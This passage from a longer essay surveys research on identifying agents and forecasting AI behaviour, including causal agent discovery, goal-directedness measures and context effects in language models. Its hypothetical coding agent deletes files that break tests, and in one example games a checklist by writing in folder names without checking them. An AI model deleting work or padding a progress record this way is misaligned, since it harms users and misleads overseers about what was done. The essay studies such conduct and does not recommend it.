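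Forecasters face a small version of the same problem when the agent can read their forecasts. Suppose the company forecasts the probability f that the coding agent will delete old files, and writes the forecast in the agent's notes. A higher forecast makes the agent more careful, so the actual probability is 30% − f/2. If the company forecasts 30%, the actual rate falls to 15%. If it then corrects the forecast to 15%, the rate rises to 22.5%. The only forecast that matches the actual rate is 20%, which the company can find by solving f = 30% − f/2.

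## Finding agents by intervening on their surroundings

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as effectively as a valve that an engineer chose for the job. You can't distinguish the two from records of the water flow, but you can by widening the pipe. The engineer will fit a larger valve once told about the change, but the rock will stay the same size.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this difference to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Some other definitions count a system as an agent when a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that these definitions consider only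 what a system actually does, so they could count the rock as an agent.

The definition matters for prediction because it identifies systems whose past behaviour may be a poor guide once their surroundings change. Someone who has watched both the rock and the firm for a year can still predict what the rock will do in the wider pipe, but knows only what the firm charged its old customers, which may differ from what it will charge new ones.

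### Two kinds of intervention

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first from outside can change the second, even when the experimenter holds everything else fixed. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the policy used to make it.

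Their main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one the rest of the time. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is

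D → X → U

and the mechanisms, marked with a tilde, are the mouse's policy (D̃), the slipperiness p (X̃) and the cheese's odds q (Ũ).

An experimenter could pick the mouse up during one trial and put it in the left-hand square. The mouse can't prepare for this, so its policy stays the same. A mechanism intervention instead changes how things work in every trial, for instance by making the ice more slippery. The experimenter lets the mouse finish learning under the new conditions, then watches many trials to see whether its policy has changed.

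If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Going left gives it the remaining 0.30, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right. Changing p or q can reverse this:

| p | q | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
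|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | Right |

The mouse's choice flips when either p or q crosses 0.5, and flips back if the other crosses too. A smaller change may have no effect, so an experimenter who only moved q from 0.9 to 0.6 would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores where the cheese is.

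### From experiments to agents

The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. **Draw the edges.** Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms. With q fixed at 0.9, lowering p to 0.25 changes the mouse's policy, which gives the edge X̃ → D̃. With p fixed at 0.75, lowering q to 0.1 gives Ũ → D̃.
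2. **Cut the effects of the cause.** Suppose the mouse now has the same chance of cheese in every square. It stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The edge X̃ → D̃ fails this test. The edge Ũ → D̃ passes, because nothing in the graph lies downstream of U.
3. **Cut the effects of the decision.** Suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to the cheese's odds, and Ũ → D̃ disappears. This is the desired result, because a response that continued would have some other explanation than the decision's consequences.
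4. **Label the variables.** An edge that survives the second step and disappears in the third is a terminal edge. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal edge is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal edge is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither, so there is one agent. In a simple chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, no mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agents.

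### What the procedure needs

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, and contains at least one of each.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent chooses optimally, given what the other agents do.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
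- Only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes through any deterministic function.

The procedure assumes that agents choose optimally, which real learners often don't. A mouse that was slow to learn about ice might not respond to it, and the procedure would then draw no edge. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure finds every real decision but may also label other variables as decisions.

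The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes, an instance of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe. In one example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. The procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the reading's correctness a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the reading's correctness instead. Kenton and colleagues find each description reasonable. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton et al., 2024) adds the qualification that the method works for a given set of variables.

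The experiments take a lot of work. In the comments on the *Discovering Agents* announcement, one of the team estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts the pairs to test, but the procedure as written may also have to test each pair under many settings of the other variables. The mouse example has six variables, including the mechanisms, so it has 30 ordered pairs. With two settings per variable, the other four variables can be set in 16 ways for each pair, which gives up to 480 comparisons. The eight parts of the running example, with their mechanisms, would need up to 3.9 million. If one of the learners is a neural network in training, every new setting of the mechanisms may require another training run.

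The same author suggested merging variables to reduce the work required, but expected that this could change the number of agents found. The author thought the work was mainly useful conceptually, because describing an experiment that someone could run in principle clarifies what a claim about agency means. In a separate thread, a commenter argued that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it explains how to identify them, because it doesn't specify what counts as a policy in a physical system.

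### One agent or two

An actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, has two trained parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues define the actor's utility as the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility as how closely its estimates match the actual reward. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world, the critic's estimates change. The actor's choices also change, but only because the critic's estimates did. The procedure therefore finds two agents.

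If the modeller includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the procedure finds one agent, which acts to get reward. This description and the finer one, which separates the actor from the critic, are both accurate, but they support different predictions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and an experimenter swaps the rewards. The one-agent description predicts that the learner will switch actions. But if an engineer froze the critic before the swap, the actor would keep choosing the action that now gives no reward, and predicting this requires the finer description.

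Another plausible diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. It wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used it to question whether such diagrams could reveal a system's incentives. The procedure avoids the diagram's mistake by showing that the actor also adapts, in response to the critic's scores.

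The grouping rule can also group decisions made at different times. In another example, a learner makes two decisions in a row, and a human can override either. The procedure assigns both decisions to one agent because they serve the same utility.

The same rule fails when separate agents want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues describe an assistance game in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human and the robot share one utility, and each makes two decisions. The procedure assumes that each connected group belongs to one agent, which is false here, so it assigns all four decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what each agent can recall might separate the two agents.

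Treating a human and the robot that assists them as one agent would mislead a forecaster. Suppose the human is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the robot acts before the human has given any sign of which. A single agent that knew the preference would always fetch the right drink, but the robot will fetch it only half the time. A coding agent and its sub-agent may present a similar problem, because they work on the same request but read different files.

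The procedure can also miss an agent. If someone's action affects only another person's utility, as when they do a favour hoping for one in return, the procedure classifies the action as chance because it has no direct path to the first person's utility. Their general policy of doing favours may well benefit them, though.

### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room gets cold. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room instead, the thermostat keeps turning it on, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

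They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally isn't, because once it is frozen it doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses an example from CoinRun, a video game where the player must collect a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put a coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. A second program, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was. Changing the coin's position during training therefore led to a different policy, while moving the coin after training didn't alter the first program's policy.

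The second program's weights were frozen too, which complicates the distinction. Ward and colleagues count its response to the coin's position as adaptation, but the program could equally be applying one fixed rule, "go to the coin", to different pictures.

A diagram that includes the process that created a policy can reveal influences that a diagram of the policy alone leaves out. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had found this design safe because the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, the model will reflect how recommendations change people, and the system's policy will adapt to that effect.

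To predict a model's next action, a forecaster who knows its frozen weights doesn't need to know about the training process, because training affects the action only through the weights. The process matters for predicting the next version of the model, after the developer has changed the tasks or the rewards. One author, replying to comments, hoped to study "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without being remade. People are an example, but a spinal reflex is not, because its usefulness comes from evolution.

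### Which part of a language-model agent adapts

Language models seem to adapt without being retrained, because a model with frozen weights can respond to new information in its context. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe adaptation as happening at different speeds. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They note that language models learn during training and can also learn from a prompt.

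Whether a frozen model counts as an agent depends on what we mean by its policy. If the policy is the function from complete histories to actions, freezing the weights fixes it. If the policy is the rule the agent follows in one run, given what the agent has kept from earlier runs, the policy can change while the weights stay the same.

Kenton and colleagues use the second meaning in an appendix about repeated games. A learner pulls a lever and receives a reward, which affects its policy in the next round. Leaving the first round out of the graph turns this effect into an edge from the reward's mechanism to the policy. A commenter on the announcement objected that dividing behaviour into rounds is risky because people can change their policy in response to a single event. A modeller who treats a whole run as one round would miss any learning within it.

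In a language-model agent, the information that passes from one round to the next may be in the weights, the context or the memory store. An experimenter can find out which by changing the environment and blocking these routes one at a time. Suppose that our coding agent deletes old files in 30% of the runs on a project with the disk-space note. Deleting them used to be harmless, but a programmer changes the project so that it makes the tests fail. We could then compare four versions of the agent:

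| Version after the change | What a fall in deletions would show |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights, with the context and memory reset before every run | The agent can discover the change and respond within a single run |
| Frozen weights, with records of earlier runs kept | The weights and the retained records adapt together |
| A fresh copy of the weights, given those records | The records are enough to transfer the new behaviour |
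| Weights trained further on the changed project, with the original context | The training process has put the change into the weights |

The retained text can't act on its own, so "the context adapts" is shorthand for a model and its context adapting together. Giving the same text to a different model would show how much the result depends on the weights.

We would also need a version of step three in Kenton and colleagues' procedure. We could make the tests fail equally often whether or not the agent deletes anything. If deletions still drop by as much, the agent is reacting to reports of failure rather than to the consequences of deleting files.

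The answer could make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the agent still has a 30% chance of deleting files in each run until it does so and breaks the tests. It then records the problem, and the chance falls to 5% in later runs. Over 100 runs, the first deletion happens in about the third run on average and about five more follow, making roughly six in total. Someone who relied on the old records and assumed that frozen weights meant fixed behaviour would expect 30 deletions.

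Run and Ding (2026) list similar requirements in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that learn through context alone. An experiment should show that behaviour changes after the environment does, without any weight updates. It should also compare the agent with one that has no memory, one with outdated memories, and one that knows the current rule. Run and Ding write that many papers on language-model agents lack such controls, so an apparent case of learning may just reflect instruction-following or a memory of a nearly identical task.

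### What the experiments have found

Ward and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-4 by adding information to its prompt. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. The weights were the same both times, so the added text caused the change in its advice.

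Another example from Ward and colleagues shows why such evidence is hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm. So a sentence meant to fix one outcome can also change other things that affect the answer.

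*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead intervened on reasoning text, inserting the model's second-choice action into its reasoning in 201 cases. The model always switched to that action if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, but switched only 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. This is good evidence that the reasoning text belongs inside the boundary when forecasting the next action. The experiment doesn't test Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it didn't change the actions' effects on the world.

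*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) did change those effects. It tested Centaur, a language model built to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds switched after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the newly better option, and in some runs it didn't shift. Having the relevant results in its context didn't guarantee that the model would adapt to them.

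Agents working in a computer terminal have a similar problem. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested seven language models on pairs of tasks with the same goal. In the second task of each pair, the environment was changed so that a strategy that had worked would fail, but there was still another way to succeed. Telling the models about the change closed a substantial part of the resulting performance gap, so at least some of the difficulty lay in discovering the change. Kenton and colleagues leave out this step by assuming that agents can respond appropriately to every intervention.

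An experimenter could also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to the environment with attempts to read the agent's beliefs and plans from its activations. The combination might distinguish an agent that missed a change from one that noticed it but kept its old strategy.

Experimenters can also change what an agent gains by succeeding. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models produced essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Paired prompts differed only in the promised consequence of success, such as which group of people or animals it would save. Judges compared the results without seeing the promised consequences. The paper reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, an outcome that a model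 says it prefers may not be a utility that it adapts its work to.

The clearest comparison between learning in context and learning in weights is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026). They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Tasks in the same environment shared features, so experience with one could help with the next. The agent could keep records of earlier attempts in its context, update its weights, or do both. The weight updates used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes better-than-average attempts more likely. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task.

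| | No earlier attempts in context | Successful earlier attempts in context |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen weights** | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| **Weights updated with GRPO** | 37.0% | 51.6% |

These average success rates show that a model can improve considerably with frozen weights if its context retains its experience. Training the weights also helped, but less on average. On the database tasks, GRPO alone reached 33.1%, slightly more than the 32.7% reached by the best method using context alone. Another training method, which taught the model to imitate a version of itself with extra information, lowered the average to 27.1%.

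The experiment separates the two routes well, but the rules of each environment never changed, so it doesn't show whether an agent would abandon a strategy that stopped working. Run and Ding warn that old successes in the context can keep an agent repeating outdated behaviour.

In the database tasks, as Mirtaheri and colleagues kept more attempts in the context, the agent increasingly submitted answers without first querying the database. Adding GRPO brought back many of these queries. An agent that seldom checks the database might take longer to notice a change in it, so two agents with success rates as close as 49.4% and 51.6% could still respond quite differently to the change.

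## Drawing the boundary where goals predict best

Changing an agent's surroundings and waiting for it to relearn takes a lot of work. A forecaster can often learn something with less effort by assuming that a system has beliefs and a goal, predicting what it would do, and checking the prediction against its behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which applies the laws of nature to a system's parts, and the design stance, which relies on what someone built the system to do. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of a clockwork clock. We could work out that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes by studying its springs and wheels, or just by relying on the fact that it was built to keep time. A chess computer's circuits could in principle be traced, but doing so is hopeless in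 practice, so its opponent does better to assume that it wants to win.

We could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes Dennett's reply that a system has beliefs and desires only if we need the intentional stance to predict it reliably and in detail. We don't need it for the lectern, whose behaviour we can predict just as well with physics. Critics object that this makes agency depend on the observer, since a scientist who could calculate the path of every particle in a person wouldn't need the stance for people either. This dependence matters less to a forecaster, whose predictions always depend on what they know and can compute.

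Dennett's idea suggests a test for boundaries. For each candidate boundary, we fit one description based on goals and another that maps inputs to outputs, and compare how well they forecast held-out behaviour. The descriptions have to forecast the same actions for every candidate, because otherwise a boundary with more outputs would have more to predict.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the two descriptions into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. If both are equally likely at the start, then after inputs x and actions y,

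P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_g is the probability of the actions, averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over many possible devices. Both averages give more weight to the goals or devices that have predicted well so far, so each is in effect a running forecast of the next action.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks its move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent heads for a balloon by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves and scored each description by its surprise, −ln P, where lower is better:

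| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight until it meets a wall, then turns | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle that went straight to a balloon is an agent. The one that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The triangle on the switching path counts as an agent only if the agent description lets goals change. Without that, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description.

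The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device. But guessing uniformly among four directions would score 138.6, better than either description, so the 92% only means that the device description fit less badly than the other one.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of its apparently arbitrary weights. Once frozen, the network wouldn't adapt if the rules changed, so it generally wouldn't be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The two tests can therefore disagree about the same system.

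### How much a goal improves the forecast

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build the comparison with random guessing into their measure. They don't want to assume that a goal-directed system is good at reaching its goal, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids adding any other assumptions. For a single decision d in situation s with utility U, these policies have the form

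π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × U(d, s))

When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy picks the best option more reliably. With n options, the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes toward it 80% of the time, and it predicts the mouse 0.28 bits better than a coin toss (0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses). A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always goes away from it, because β can be negative.

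The team tested the measure in CliffWorld, a windy grid of 40 squares with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top. The agent's score fell toward zero as its moves were made more random. In another test, the team enlarged the goal from one square to four and used the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies could reach the larger goal by luck. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it had been given predicted its behaviour better.

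The experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, so records alone aren't enough.

### A coding agent that looks aimless without its notes

Both methods take the boundary as given, but we can repeat them with different boundaries. Suppose the coding agent's project has eight folders, and in each run a single model call picks one to check for unused files. The scaffold then adds the folder's name to the memory file, which is the only record of what the agent has checked. The agent picks at random from the unlisted folders, so it finishes in eight runs.

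An observer who draws the boundary around a single call, leaving out the file, sees the same request produce a different folder each time. All eight folders are equally likely, so each choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, and no goal reduces it. An observer who includes the file can assume the goal is to check every folder. This leaves eight options in the first run, seven in the second and so on, for an average of log₂(8!)/8 = 1.91 bits per choice.

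| Boundary | Lookup table from inputs to choices | Goal of checking every folder |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls, without the file | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Model and memory file | 3 bits for a list it hasn't met before | 1.91 bits |

If we count the file as part of the agent and assume the goal, we save 8.7 bits over eight runs, meaning the observed choices are about 416 times as probable as they would be under random picking. The lookup table could eventually do as well, but it has to learn each of the 255 possible lists with at least one folder left separately.

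A short rule, "pick a folder that isn't on the list", predicts these choices as well as the goal does, much as a thermostat is about as easy to describe by a rule as by a purpose. The goal becomes more useful if something unexpected happens, such as a folder being locked, because it gives the forecaster reason to expect that the agent will try to get in or come back later. With either description, the forecaster needs the list, or a log of earlier runs from which to rebuild it.

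### Beliefs and goals in language models

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies something close to this boundary test to the beliefs of language models. The researchers asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test. Some questions required a probability and others a decision. For each case, the researchers used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate for subjects and ways of posing the decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit the method.

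They then asked whether a belief belongs to the weights or to one instance. For each case, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write several separate passages of reasoning, then asked further questions after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from which passage it was continuing. An answer was generally easier to predict from other answers that followed the same passage than from answers that followed different passages, though those still helped. For these questions, drawing the boundary around the instance gives the best predictions, but much of what the instance believes comes from the weights.

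Goals have been harder to identify. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* fitted values to the squares of a grid from the moves of an agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves with activations from before the model's reasoning, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. They predicted 45.2% with activations from after the reasoning. Part of the difference may come from a change in behaviour, because the researchers made the model act without reasoning in the "before" condition.

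An agent can also look aimless because it lacks ability or has the facts wrong. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

They estimated those abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In spring 2025, most models scored below 1. Many could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when they also had to build a tower. A forecaster who knew only a model's abilities would have expected better towers than the models built.

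*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for mistaken beliefs by decoding a rough map of the grid from an agent's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The goal was still a reasonable guide to those moves if the forecaster included the agent's picture of the grid inside the boundary. Other mistakes had a different source. When the researchers left a useless key on the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

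### Accidental success

A description that assigns probability P to a behaviour can encode it in about −log₂ P bits, so predicting behaviour well amounts to compressing it. Kenton and colleagues object to defining agency in terms of compression because a single yes-or-no choice is already only one bit long, and naming a goal can't make it shorter. The objection is fair for one-off choices but matters less for an agent with a long record. In the folder example, eight choices were enough to save 8.7 bits.

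Their other objection concerns the rock that blocks a pipe by luck. Suppose only one of 100 possible sizes fits, and the rock is that size. If a modeller treats its size as a choice among the 100, the rock gets the highest possible MEG score, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the modeller gives the rock only one option, it scores zero.

Changing the pipe would show that the rock is not goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under interventions for this reason, but leave it to future work. They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' method because it finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller has labelled some variables as mechanisms, even though the model without those labels has essentially the same causal structure.

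### Too many goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a room without cheese, a mouse looking for it and a mouse wandering get the same goal-directedness score. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance* and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) take a similar view. The second paper says there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and doubts that such methods can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

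A forecaster can accept this as long as the competing goals lead to the same forecasts. In the folder example, "check every folder" and "get every folder onto the list" predict the same choices, because the scaffold lists a folder only after the agent has checked it. But if a programmer lets the agent edit the list directly, the second goal predicts that it will type in all eight names and stop. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent whose choices affect a later outcome only through an intermediate step will appear at least as goal-directed toward that step as toward the outcome. So if a manager's report depends only on the list, MEG can't show that the agent is pursuing the report rather than the list.

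Observing an agent in varied environments can separate such goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally, sees everything relevant and generalises perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. The same paper cites *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which proves that errors in an agent's picture of the world and changes in its circumstances strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals.

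Trivial goals, such as doing exactly what the system did, fit any record perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues exclude these by defining goals over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. Penalising complicated goals is another option, and testing on held-out records also helps. If the agent checked its eight folders in a particular order, the goal of following that order fits the record perfectly but has only a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching the order in the next project.

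The held-out cases need to differ enough from the cases used to find the goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But when the same models did writing tasks, promising a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one produced the better piece 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

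## How weights, context and persona shape a language model's behaviour

A language model's weights are the same in every conversation, so someone who knows only which model is running can at best predict its average behaviour across contexts. That prediction is accurate only if context has little effect on the model's behaviour.

### What the weights predict on their own

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested how much a model's task affects its choices. Five models chose between pairs of options more than 1.2 million times in total, across five settings in which they worked on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script or no task at all. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons, which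 covered every pair of settings for each model and question. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

Another experiment estimated how much each model valued 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed much the same across writing tasks, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treats ten lives in one region as equal to one in another might therefore treat about 25 as equal to one when it is writing something else.

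All five models favoured countries of the Global South more in the video script than they did on average, and countries of the Global North more when they had no task. Researchers often test models with no task, so a forecaster who treats such results as a model's average will overestimate how much it favours the Global North.

Smaller changes to a prompt, such as its wording or the order of answer options, can also change a model's answers. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a measure of risk-taking was 0.363 higher on average when the prompt described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. The gap was the same size when conversational wording replaced the fixed templates, and answers differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeated runs of one prompt. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures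 of opinions and measured how far their answers moved. Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the direction in which they moved, so part of what looked like a value was a tendency to pick options by position.

Even when the weights and context are known, random sampling can change a model's answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked models each question five times at a low temperature of 0.2. More than half of the subjective questions got inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematical problems hardly varied.

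*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) gives two measures that separate these sources of variation. For a given run, rerun consistency is the share of the prompt's other runs that give the same answer. If seven of ten runs answer "yes", each of those seven has a consistency of 6/9, or 67%. Counterfactual sensitivity is how much less often an answer appears when a given part of the prompt is removed, where 1 means it never appears. The paper computes sensitivity only for answers that appear in at least 70% of the original runs, so that chance variation doesn't look like an effect of the missing text. This rule would exclude our coding agent's deletions, which occur in at most 30% of runs. Measuring sensitivity for rare but harmful actions therefore takes many more runs.

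Context may matter more for stronger models. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15. Yet when Smolin and Wilder inferred models' beliefs from some of their answers and used them to predict the other answers, the predictions were much worse for weaker models. These results are compatible, because a capable model may answer consistently within one context and still change its answers when the context changes.

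### Context as a temporary change to the weights

If a prompt contains several pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a new input, a language model can often work out the pattern and apply it. Researchers call this in-context learning and first noted it in GPT-3. The weights don't change, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the output is the same as if they had.

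Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines the current token, x, with information from the context, C. A small network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let A(C, x) be the attention layer's output with the context and A(x) its output without it. The block gives the same output without the context if we add this matrix to W:

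ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖², where δ = A(C, x) − A(x)

Here δ is what the context adds to the attention layer's output, and ‖A(x)‖ is the length of the vector A(x), which must not be zero. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives exactly W δ, the contribution that was missing.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Attention produces A(x) = (1, 0) without the context and A(C, x) = (1, 1) with it, so δ = (0, 1).

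- With the context, multiplying by W gives (2, 1).
- The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + ΔW has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).
- Without the context, multiplying (1, 0) by these new weights also gives (2, 1).

ΔW has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. A square matrix with 5,000 rows has 25 million entries, but 10,000 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it. ΔW is the smallest change that produces the right input to the rest of the network.

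The change depends on the token, however. For another token, attention might give (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The correct result is again (2, 1), but the new weights from the example leave (0, 1) unchanged, as the old weights did. In general, no single fixed change to the weights reproduces a context's effect exactly for every token.

Dherin and colleagues extended the theorem to stacks of blocks with the shortcut connections that real transformers use, where the context also changes a vector that the block adds. They checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. For a one-layer model, they also computed a fixed "thought patch", the single change that best matches the separate changes for a sample of up to 100 inputs. With larger samples, the patch also came close to reproducing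 the context's effect on new inputs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory further but leaves models trained on language for later work.

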